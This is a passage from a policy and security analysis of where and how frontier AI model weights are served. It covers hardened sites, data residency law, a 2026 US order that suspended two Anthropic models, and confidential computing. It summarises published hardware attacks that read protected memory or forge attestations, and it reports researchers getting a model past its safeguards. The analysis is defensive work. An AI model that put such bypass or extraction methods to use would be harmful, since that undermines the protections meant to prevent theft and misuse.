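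A developer serving 2.5 gigawatts might still want more than five sites, because a sixth would reduce the spare chips needed by another 0.125 gigawatts, worth about $5.5 billion at the construction cost used earlier. This saves money only if the spare chips would otherwise be idle. For the strongest model alone, which might need 0.5 gigawatts, five sites of 0.125 gigawatts each could survive the loss of one. Sites of that size are much easier to find than gigawatt campuses, and a developer could place them on different power grids or in different countries.

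## What would customers and governments abroad gain or lose?

If a developer put all its hardened sites in the United States, customers in other countries would have to send their requests across a border. Most would hardly notice the extra fraction of a second. They would have more reason to worry about whether their own laws let the data leave and whether the US government might block the responses, as it did in June 2026.

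Criminals or spies with a stolen model could attack a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Boston, so customers and governments abroad would also benefit from better protected weights, and they wouldn't have to pay for the security. And a developer confident in its security might sell them models that it would otherwise withhold.

### Which laws require local processing?

A data residency requirement obliges a company to store or process data in a given country or region. EU data protection law mainly restricts transfers, though it is often cited as a residency requirement. Companies need a legal basis to send personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* describes two common legal bases. In an adequacy decision, the European Commission finds that another country protects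 data to an "essentially equivalent" standard. Under standard contractual clauses, the recipient promises to protect the data. A German insurer could use either to send claims to a model in Virginia.

Transatlantic data-transfer frameworks have proved fragile. The European Court of Justice struck down one in 2015 and its successor in 2020 because US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). A third survived its first court challenge in September 2025, but the French politician who brought it appealed the next month. If this framework were also struck down, a developer with a high-security site in Europe could keep European requests there. A developer with only US sites would have to rely on contractual clauses, which the 2020 ruling made harder to use.

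Some sector rules are stricter. In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India ordered payment companies to store payment data only in India. It later clarified that they could process a payment abroad if they deleted the foreign copy within a day. A high-security data center abroad could comply by keeping no data after it responded. But Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). For an Indian payment company, Anthropic would presumably have to keep those records in India.

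Governments can also set stricter terms when they buy services. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard under the act, and that the other 90% would stay open to all suppliers.

| Customer | What the rule or contract restricts | Could a US site serve it? |
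|---|---|---|
| Company with no personal or regulated data | Usually nothing | Yes |
| EU company with customers' personal data | Transfers out of the European Economic Area | Yes, with a legal basis for the transfer |
| Indian payment company | Storage abroad | Only if no payment data stays abroad for more than a day |
| Bank that has promised its clients regional processing | Processing outside the region | Not without new contracts |
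| European buyer under the proposed sovereignty standard | Probably the supplier's nationality as well as the location | Probably not |

The customers in the last two rows could use a weaker model at an ordinary local site. Some other customers could remove personal details before sending a request. This works well for code but badly for medical histories, which may identify a patient even without a name.

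### The security case for staying at home

A site abroad gives its local staff, its landlord and the host government physical access to machines that hold the weights. Brookings adds that the host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Even close allies' laws do not always fit US interests. Locked doors and limits on outbound data are designed to stop thieves, and they offer much less protection against a government that can give orders to the people running the site.

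Brookings also warns that a host country could use data centers to put pressure on the United States during a dispute, because they are expensive and slow to replace. This is a serious concern for a training cluster but a smaller one for a serving site, because other sites already hold the same model. A developer that lost two foreign sites out of five could still carry most of its load. Having more sites doesn't protect against theft, though, because a thief could steal the model from any one of them.

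The Brookings paper says the risk of foreign hosting depends on who operates the site, what runs there and how closely the host's aims match those of the United States. It does not conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, Leicht says many countries haven't even started thinking about how to secure data centers. That is a good reason not to put model weights in those countries' existing buildings, but a weaker objection to a purpose-built site in, say, Japan or the Netherlands.

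### What happened to the US rule on weights?

The United States briefly had an export rule that dealt directly with this problem. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included restrictions on exporting model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls these restrictions the first of their kind.

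These restrictions covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that they exempted openly published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send controlled weights to most of the world, but BIS planned to require "stringent security conditions" for storing the most advanced ones abroad, which came close to legally requiring hardened sites there.

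The rule also limited chip exports. It left exports to 18 allies almost unrestricted, capped exports to most other countries and barred exports to countries under US arms embargoes. The caps annoyed some allies because the rule treated much of eastern Europe less favorably than western Europe.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the rule was still legally in effect, and that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office found the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. On November 19, 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

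Under the new rule, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. "Significant" means the equivalent of about 760 NVIDIA H100s, a chip from 2022. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless a qualifying US-based company will use them.

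General US export rules now regulate who a foreign data center's customers are more closely than how the center protects American model weights. A US developer opening a site in Japan today would have to check who rents computing power there, but no export classification specific to weights would apply to the model. Individual licenses can add security conditions, though.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

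On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report reached the US government.

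On June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees, from using either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the directive as an "is-informed letter". Lawfare, a law and national security publication, explains that such a letter imposes a license requirement immediately, with no period for public comment. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept running.

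A British member of Parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among those cut off, though it reports that the agency was still negotiating for access days earlier. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The EU opened talks with the White House, and a US customer with employees in Canada sued.

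On June 26, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. These were more than 100 US institutions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, which cites the news site Semafor. The same day, OpenAI said it would initially limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

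The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to future models. It was still discussing with officials when its foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

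The directive controlled the models and access to them, regardless of where the weights were stored. It treated remote use as an export, although Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised since 2009 that remote access to hosted software was not an export. Anthropic was already selling Claude through cloud regions on several continents. Any copies of Fable 5 in Europe were no help to Europeans, because Anthropic controlled the copies and obeyed the order.

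### Was it a kill switch?

The French AI and Digital Council called the suspension the "materialisation" of a kill switch that Europeans had long feared. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, drew the lesson that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes in *The Anthropic episode* that the United States aimed the order at Europe. In his reading, officials wanted the models offline for everybody, and export control was the strongest tool they could use immediately. The order named foreigners because export control regulates foreigners, but American users lost access too.

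This argument is persuasive about the June 12 cutoff but less so about what followed. When access to Mythos 5 began to return, US organizations got it first, so allied defenders had to wait longer than American ones, whatever officials intended. Christakis himself accepts that the dependence is real, since one government withdrew the models worldwide at short notice.

The export controls on Anthropic's models probably did little immediate damage. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) pointed out that customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to open models only months behind, and that European governments had not yet built leading American models deeply into their services. A similar order in a few years could do far more harm. Buying from two American developers gives some protection if an order targets only one, but the restrictions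 on GPT-5.6 showed that the same government can limit both.

### Could allies host some of the sites?

Leicht proposes that allied countries offer American companies cheap or guaranteed electricity for data centers in exchange for contracts that commit the companies to keep providing frontier models. If a company broke its contract, the host country could cut the power and leave it with an expensive data center it couldn't use. If the US government tried to restrict access, the companies that had invested would lobby hard against it.

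AI Frontiers likewise argues that hosting data centers would give Europe bargaining power because leading developers are short of chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay a rival $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity.

Such deals have a weakness because a contract binds the company, but the company still has to obey its own government. In June, Anthropic switched off its best models the day it received the government's order. If the host country cut the power in response, it would punish the company without restoring the service. The threat might still deter Washington, especially if allies held two-fifths of the hardened capacity instead of a token site. But Brookings warns about giving hosts this leverage, so the United States would have to accept one of the risks it wants to avoid.

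Another possibility is a hardened site in an allied country that the American and host governments both supervise. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for one, but parts of the existing security designs would suit it. The draft SL5 standard requires two people to authorize any operation on the weights. If they came from different countries, neither government's staff could copy the weights alone. Inspectors from both governments could check the equipment before it entered the building, and the developer could supply the model on encrypted drives without linking the site to its American data centers.

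It is hard to decide who should be able to stop the model. If either government can do so alone, the ally is still exposed to another order like the one in June. If both must agree, the United States can't quickly shut down a model that turns out to be dangerous. If the ally can keep the model running over American objections, it controls a working copy of the weights, which keeping them in the United States was meant to prevent.

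A partial solution is to treat old and new models differently. The United States could keep the power to suspend the newest model immediately, while the agreement would let the allied site keep running the previous one. A suspension would then set the ally back by months instead of cutting it off from frontier AI altogether. Anthropic's customers had roughly this fallback in June, when Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, but only because the order didn't name it. A treaty could make the fallback permanent. The US government would give up some control over the older model, but theft of that model would matter less by then.

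Such a site would also solve most of the data residency problems in the table, though perhaps not for buyers who insist on a European supplier. Allies that want a site could reasonably pay the fixed costs it adds.

### Do few sites put too much power in few hands?

Serving frontier models from a few American sites seems to push toward "a world where we have two hegemons who each control part of the world", which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI, told *Fortune* he did not want, but it would add little to Washington's legal power over American developers. The June order took only one letter to one company, even though the models were served from many sites.

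Serving frontier models from a few data centers would add to the US government's physical power over them. It could surround three campuses with guards, take them over or decide whose traffic goes in. Requests from around the world would also pass through a few buildings in the US, where the authorities might demand to read them. European judges objected to similar exposure when they struck down the earlier data agreements. During a shortage, officials could press the developer to serve Americans first. Leicht expects a US government that controls access to frontier models to eventually use that access as a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes.

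Concentration would give inspectors fewer places to watch, making it harder for a developer to run an unapproved model unnoticed, but this helps only if the inspectors are independent of whoever controls the sites. The June decision was not an encouraging example. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

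Foreign governments have reason to ask for a role in oversight before the sites open, while the developer still needs their electricity, chips or customers. They could seek inspectors at each site, written reasons for any suspension, and a fixed notice period except in an emergency. Having only a few sites would make inspections much cheaper. Without such terms, allies would depend on the goodwill of the host government.

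## Can a wide fleet be protected well enough instead?

A developer could keep all its sites and try to make the weights unreadable to anyone who breaks into a site. It would then keep its capacity, cloud hosts and regional customers. The main technology for this is confidential computing, the hardware protection at issue in the dispute over Anthropic's hosts.

In the earlier risk model, going from 50 equally risky sites to three cuts the combined site risk about 17-fold. To get the same benefit with all 50 sites open, the developer would have to prevent about 94% of the thefts that would otherwise succeed at a site.

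### How confidential inference works

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to serve a model this way. Pattern Labs, a security company, is now called Irregular. Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud provider's servers in Frankfurt:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and puts the file in the provider's ordinary storage. A thief who copies the file can't use it without the key.
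2. The provider starts a protected environment on a server. The hardware blocks everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading this environment's memory. A small program inside it will load and run the model.
3. The hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of that program and signs it. This signed report is the attestation. It also contains a new public key from the protected environment.
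4. A key-release service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key so that only that environment can open it, and sends it over.
5. The environment decrypts the weights, loads them into the AI chips and starts answering requests.

NVIDIA has published a reference design that uses the same sequence to run a developer's model on a customer's premises. The design is meant to protect the model from the customer and from whoever operates the machines. SpaceXAI and Dell already use NVIDIA's technology to protect proprietary weights on Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. If developers trust this protection, they may put their weights in many more buildings.

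The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key-release service runs. The easiest choice is the cloud provider's own key service, but then the provider could decrypt the weights, and so could a thief who took over the developer's administrator account and edited the access rules. The developer can instead run the service on its own machines, which is harder to build well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 rules as effectively requiring a third option, in which the key never leaves the protected environment.

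They also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model needs to load. This would be difficult for a large fleet. If each of 16,600 replicas has 3.6 chip failures a year, as in the earlier examples, and reloads its weights after each one, the service would handle about 160 requests a day.

### What the protection covers

Confidential computing addresses many of the concerns the critic raised in 2025 about Anthropic's cloud hosts. It is meant to keep out the host's administrators, other customers on the same machine, and hackers who control all the software around the protected environment.

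It leaves several other routes open:

- **The loading program.** A bug in it could expose the weights. An attacker who controls the computers that build it could add malicious code before anyone approves the fingerprint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties build the program separately and check that the results match.
- **Old versions.** If the key service still accepts a version with a known flaw, a thief can run that version and ask for the key.
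- **Other copies.** An unencrypted copy left over from training gets no protection.
- **The answers.** The model still has to send text out, so the site needs an outbound limit as well.
- **Outages.** NVIDIA says its software for confidential workloads doesn't cover attacks on availability, flaws in applications, or networks and storage outside the protected hardware.

A thief might also copy the encrypted file and wait for someone to break the encryption or leak the key. Weights lose value within a few years, so the file would be worth much less after a long wait, but a leaked key could make it usable at once.

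The AI chips also depend on the server's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell relies on the processor's protected environment to isolate memory and verify code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent 2025 analysis, explains that this environment holds the sensitive data before it reaches the AI chip and has full power to configure it. A thief who defeats the processor's protection may not need to attack the AI chip at all. The 2025 analysis team calls NVIDIA's technology "a major step forward", but found that it leaves some control information unencrypted and that its proprietary parts are hard to check.

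### Can someone at the machine get around it?

Researchers have repeatedly defeated the protection in Intel and AMD processors by attaching a device between the processor and its memory. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed one such attack, TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the equipment cost under $1,000. The researchers extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestations and showed they could then defeat attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips too.

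The vendors did not promise a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also says physical attacks are out of scope.

A second team went further in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, but confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from someone who has that control. With both, the researchers could read a protected environment's memory on Intel's system in its default mode. Even in Intel's stronger mode, they could make a malicious environment pass attestation as a trusted one. The attack works because the processor can confirm that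 its memory is encrypted, but not that the contents are up to date (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

These results support the critic's engineering argument in the dispute over Anthropic's hosts, since a technician with a few minutes at a server might be able to carry out such an attack. They don't show that Claude's weights are exposed, because the researchers attacked Intel's and AMD's protections on test machines, and Anthropic and its hosts may have other safeguards.

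Physical access is also easier to get than it sounds. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by the authorities. Compelled access matters most for sites abroad, where the host government can order a company to grant it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote an industry definition under which confidential computing should make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack", but an attack with a $159 device is viable for almost anyone who can reach the machine. RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 only with protection against physical attacks, so a developer can't reach either level with these products alone.

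Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) presents an attack on AMD's protection in which a malicious host uses only software to read protected memory or forge attestations. Vendors can often fix flaws like this with an update, but until every server installs it, one flaw may expose many sites.

Attestation shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on researchers who tried seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection. None stopped an attacker from showing a user one machine's valid attestation while diverting the user's data to another machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's method should make this harder, since only the attested environment can open the key. But a thief who can forge attestations could run the fake machine anywhere.

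This is especially dangerous for a wide fleet. A key service that trusts machines at 50 sites might release the weights to a thief who has compromised one server at the least secure site. The developer could reduce the risk by giving each site its own key and accepting requests only from machines on a fixed list.

In the risk model, suppose half of each site's 1% yearly risk comes from attacks through software and administrators, and half from physical attacks by people at the machines. If confidential computing stops 90% of the first kind and none of the second, each site's risk falls to 0.55%. With 50 sites and a shared risk of 5%, the chance of theft falls from about 42% to 28%. Three sites without confidential computing would have a risk of about 8%. The wide fleet would come close to that, at just under 10%, only if the developer also stopped 90% of the physical attacks.

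### What does the Rubin generation change?

NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is "now in full production". VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every data link among its 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, and describes it as the first product to provide confidential computing across a whole rack. Rack-wide protection suits frontier models because one copy of a model can occupy all 72 chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links between AI chips out of their 2025 design.

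The rack uses NVIDIA's Vera processors, so the published attacks on Intel and AMD processors don't automatically apply to it. But encrypted links alone don't prove that the rack would resist someone with tools and time, and there appears to be no published physical test of it. Thiergart and colleagues say more generally that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect the weights even when the server's main processor is compromised. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does this by removing that processor from the components the system has to trust. Building such features into commercial chips takes years, so they urge developers to negotiate with chip makers while a new generation is still being designed.

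NVIDIA's design protects only NVIDIA's chips, so a developer with a mixed fleet would need comparable protection for the rest. Anthropic, for example, would need it for its Amazon and Google chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to connect a chip that lacks built-in support for such protection to a processor's protected environment, but they warn that this method is "not airtight".

### How much speed does it cost?

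Confidential computing reduces a model's output only slightly if engineers configure it well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters produced about 1.5% less output on four chips and about 3% less on eight. With standard serving software and no tuning, the reduction reached 30–40%.

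Most of the avoidable loss comes from the commands that the main processor sends to the AI chip. Each command took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per decode step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the engineers bundled the whole step into one command, protection added only 4% to the step's time.

*EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on NVIDIA's older H200 chip, where the loss shrank as prompts and batches grew. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in reporting a low figure, but the controlled comparison makes their result fairly convincing for the setups they tested.

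A frontier service is less certain to do as well. The tests used at most eight chips in one server, and the loss of speed grew with the amount of data the chips exchanged. The tests didn't cover designs that run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, which Asad and Grunseid expect to be harder to protect efficiently. Requests with long inputs and short outputs also lost more speed, and some agents make such requests when they read long files and reply with short commands.

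Replacing a 1–3% loss of capacity would cost about $1.1 billion to $3.3 billion, based on the earlier estimate of $110 billion for 2.5 gigawatts. That is less than the $8.1 billion modeled for securing three sites, but it provides much weaker protection against physical attacks. Replacing a 35% loss would cost nearly $40 billion, so a developer should fix its software before turning on protection across the fleet.

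### Has anyone built RAND's tamper-proof device?

Confidential computing relies on approved software to keep the weights from leaking. RAND's proposed SL5 device would protect them even if the software had a flaw, because its hardware could not output the weights. The device would also have to resist attempts to open it.

No company appears to have announced such a device for frontier models since RAND proposed it in 2024. AMD has announced something related on a much smaller scale. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes chips with a layer of sensors bonded to the back. If someone damages or removes the layer, the chip won't start. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

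These AMD chips are for uses such as network equipment and defense systems. The most capable can perform 369 trillion simple operations a second, while a Rubin rack can perform 3.6 million trillion, according to VentureBeat. The figures use different number formats, but on a rough comparison, nearly 10,000 of the chips would be needed to match one rack. The AMD chips might still be useful for guarding an encryption key or controlling a hardened site's outgoing connection.

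A device for a frontier model would probably have to enclose a whole rack, which would make repairs awkward. If 5% of its 72 chips fail each year, about 14 will have failed after four years. The manufacturer could seal in 20% more chips than the model needs. Or technicians could erase the weights, open the rack, repair it and seal it again, but someone would then have to check that they had added nothing harmful. RAND would still put several armed guards around such devices, so even these devices wouldn't make an ordinary data center suitable.

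### Which models should a developer concentrate?

A developer could instead move only its most dangerous models to hardened sites. This would need far less protected capacity, perhaps half a gigawatt by the earlier estimate.

The draft SL5 standard, like the leading developers' own policies, selects models by capability thresholds. This is the most relevant criterion because it concerns the harm a thief could do. But the developer sets the threshold, runs many of the tests, and has a financial reason to conclude that a popular model falls just below the threshold.

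The withdrawn US export rule selected models by the amount of computing used to train them. Officials can check that amount more easily, but it is a less reliable indicator of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

The rule exempts closed models weaker than the best open one. This is a sensible test for when a developer can move a model from high-security data centers to ordinary sites, because guarding its weights prevents little further harm if anyone can download something equally capable.

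Another possible criterion is who may use the model. A model with a few hundred approved customers needs few chips, and those customers may accept delays and stricter checks. But limiting a model's customers doesn't always limit the number of places that hold its weights.

### The case of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to trusted organizations and sells Fable 5 to the public, but both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that route certain questions about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

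Those safeguards work only while Anthropic runs the service. A thief who took Fable 5's weights from a cloud region could run them without the rerouting and would have much the same abilities as an approved Mythos 5 customer. The model may also have been trained to refuse some requests, but thieves can remove that training.

Suppose the shared model has 3,320 replicas, a fifth of the 16,600 in the earlier estimate, and Mythos 5 customers account for 1% of its use. If Anthropic served those customers from three hardened sites, it would move about 33 replicas and leave the other 3,287 in the ordinary fleet with essentially the same weights. This would protect the customers' requests, which may describe unpatched flaws in important systems, but it would barely reduce the risk of someone stealing the model.

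A rule for concentrating models should therefore apply to the weights and everything closely derived from them, whatever the products are called. A developer in Anthropic's position would have three realistic choices. It could serve both products from hardened sites, which might take half a gigawatt or more. It could sell the public a separate, weaker model and lose some sales to rivals. Or it could delay the public release until enough protected capacity was ready.

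The last choice might have been feasible for Claude Mythos Preview, which came first. Only a handful of organizations could use it, so a small hardened site might have handled the demand. Anthropic released a public model of the same class less than three months later. That is too little time to build a hardened site, which supports Nevo's proposal to build emergency sites in advance.

High prices could make it easier to serve both products from a few sites. Axios reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and the higher price presumably reduced demand. Ordinary sites could also handle requests that the safeguards redirect to Opus 4.8, since that model can't complete the most dangerous ones.

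### Comparing the options

The table treats the tamper-proof device separately from today's confidential computing, because the two offer very different protection.

| Option | Attackers it could stop | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier models at a few hardened sites | Criminals and hosts' staff; most state attacks if the sites reach SL4 or SL5 | Published designs, but no known public service at SL5 | Needs several of the world's largest campuses |
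| Wide fleet with confidential computing | Hosts' administrators and hackers who control the server's software | On sale for NVIDIA chips; uneven for mixed fleets | A few minutes of physical access may defeat it |
| Wide fleet of tamper-proof devices | In principle, most attacks by the most capable states | No known device for a frontier model | Nobody has shown that it can work at this scale |
| Only selected models at a few hardened sites | The same as the first option, but only for those models | Same unproven designs, but one large campus might have enough capacity | Fails if the same weights are also in the ordinary fleet |

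A developer can combine hardened sites with confidential computing, since each covers a weakness in the other. The published memory attacks require physical access to the server, which is difficult to get in a building with escorts, searches and locked racks. Confidential computing limits what a bribed administrator inside that building can read. At ordinary sites, the developer could add locked cages and inspect servers on delivery. These measures would make brief physical access harder to arrange, but would do much less against a host that controls both the cage and the guards.
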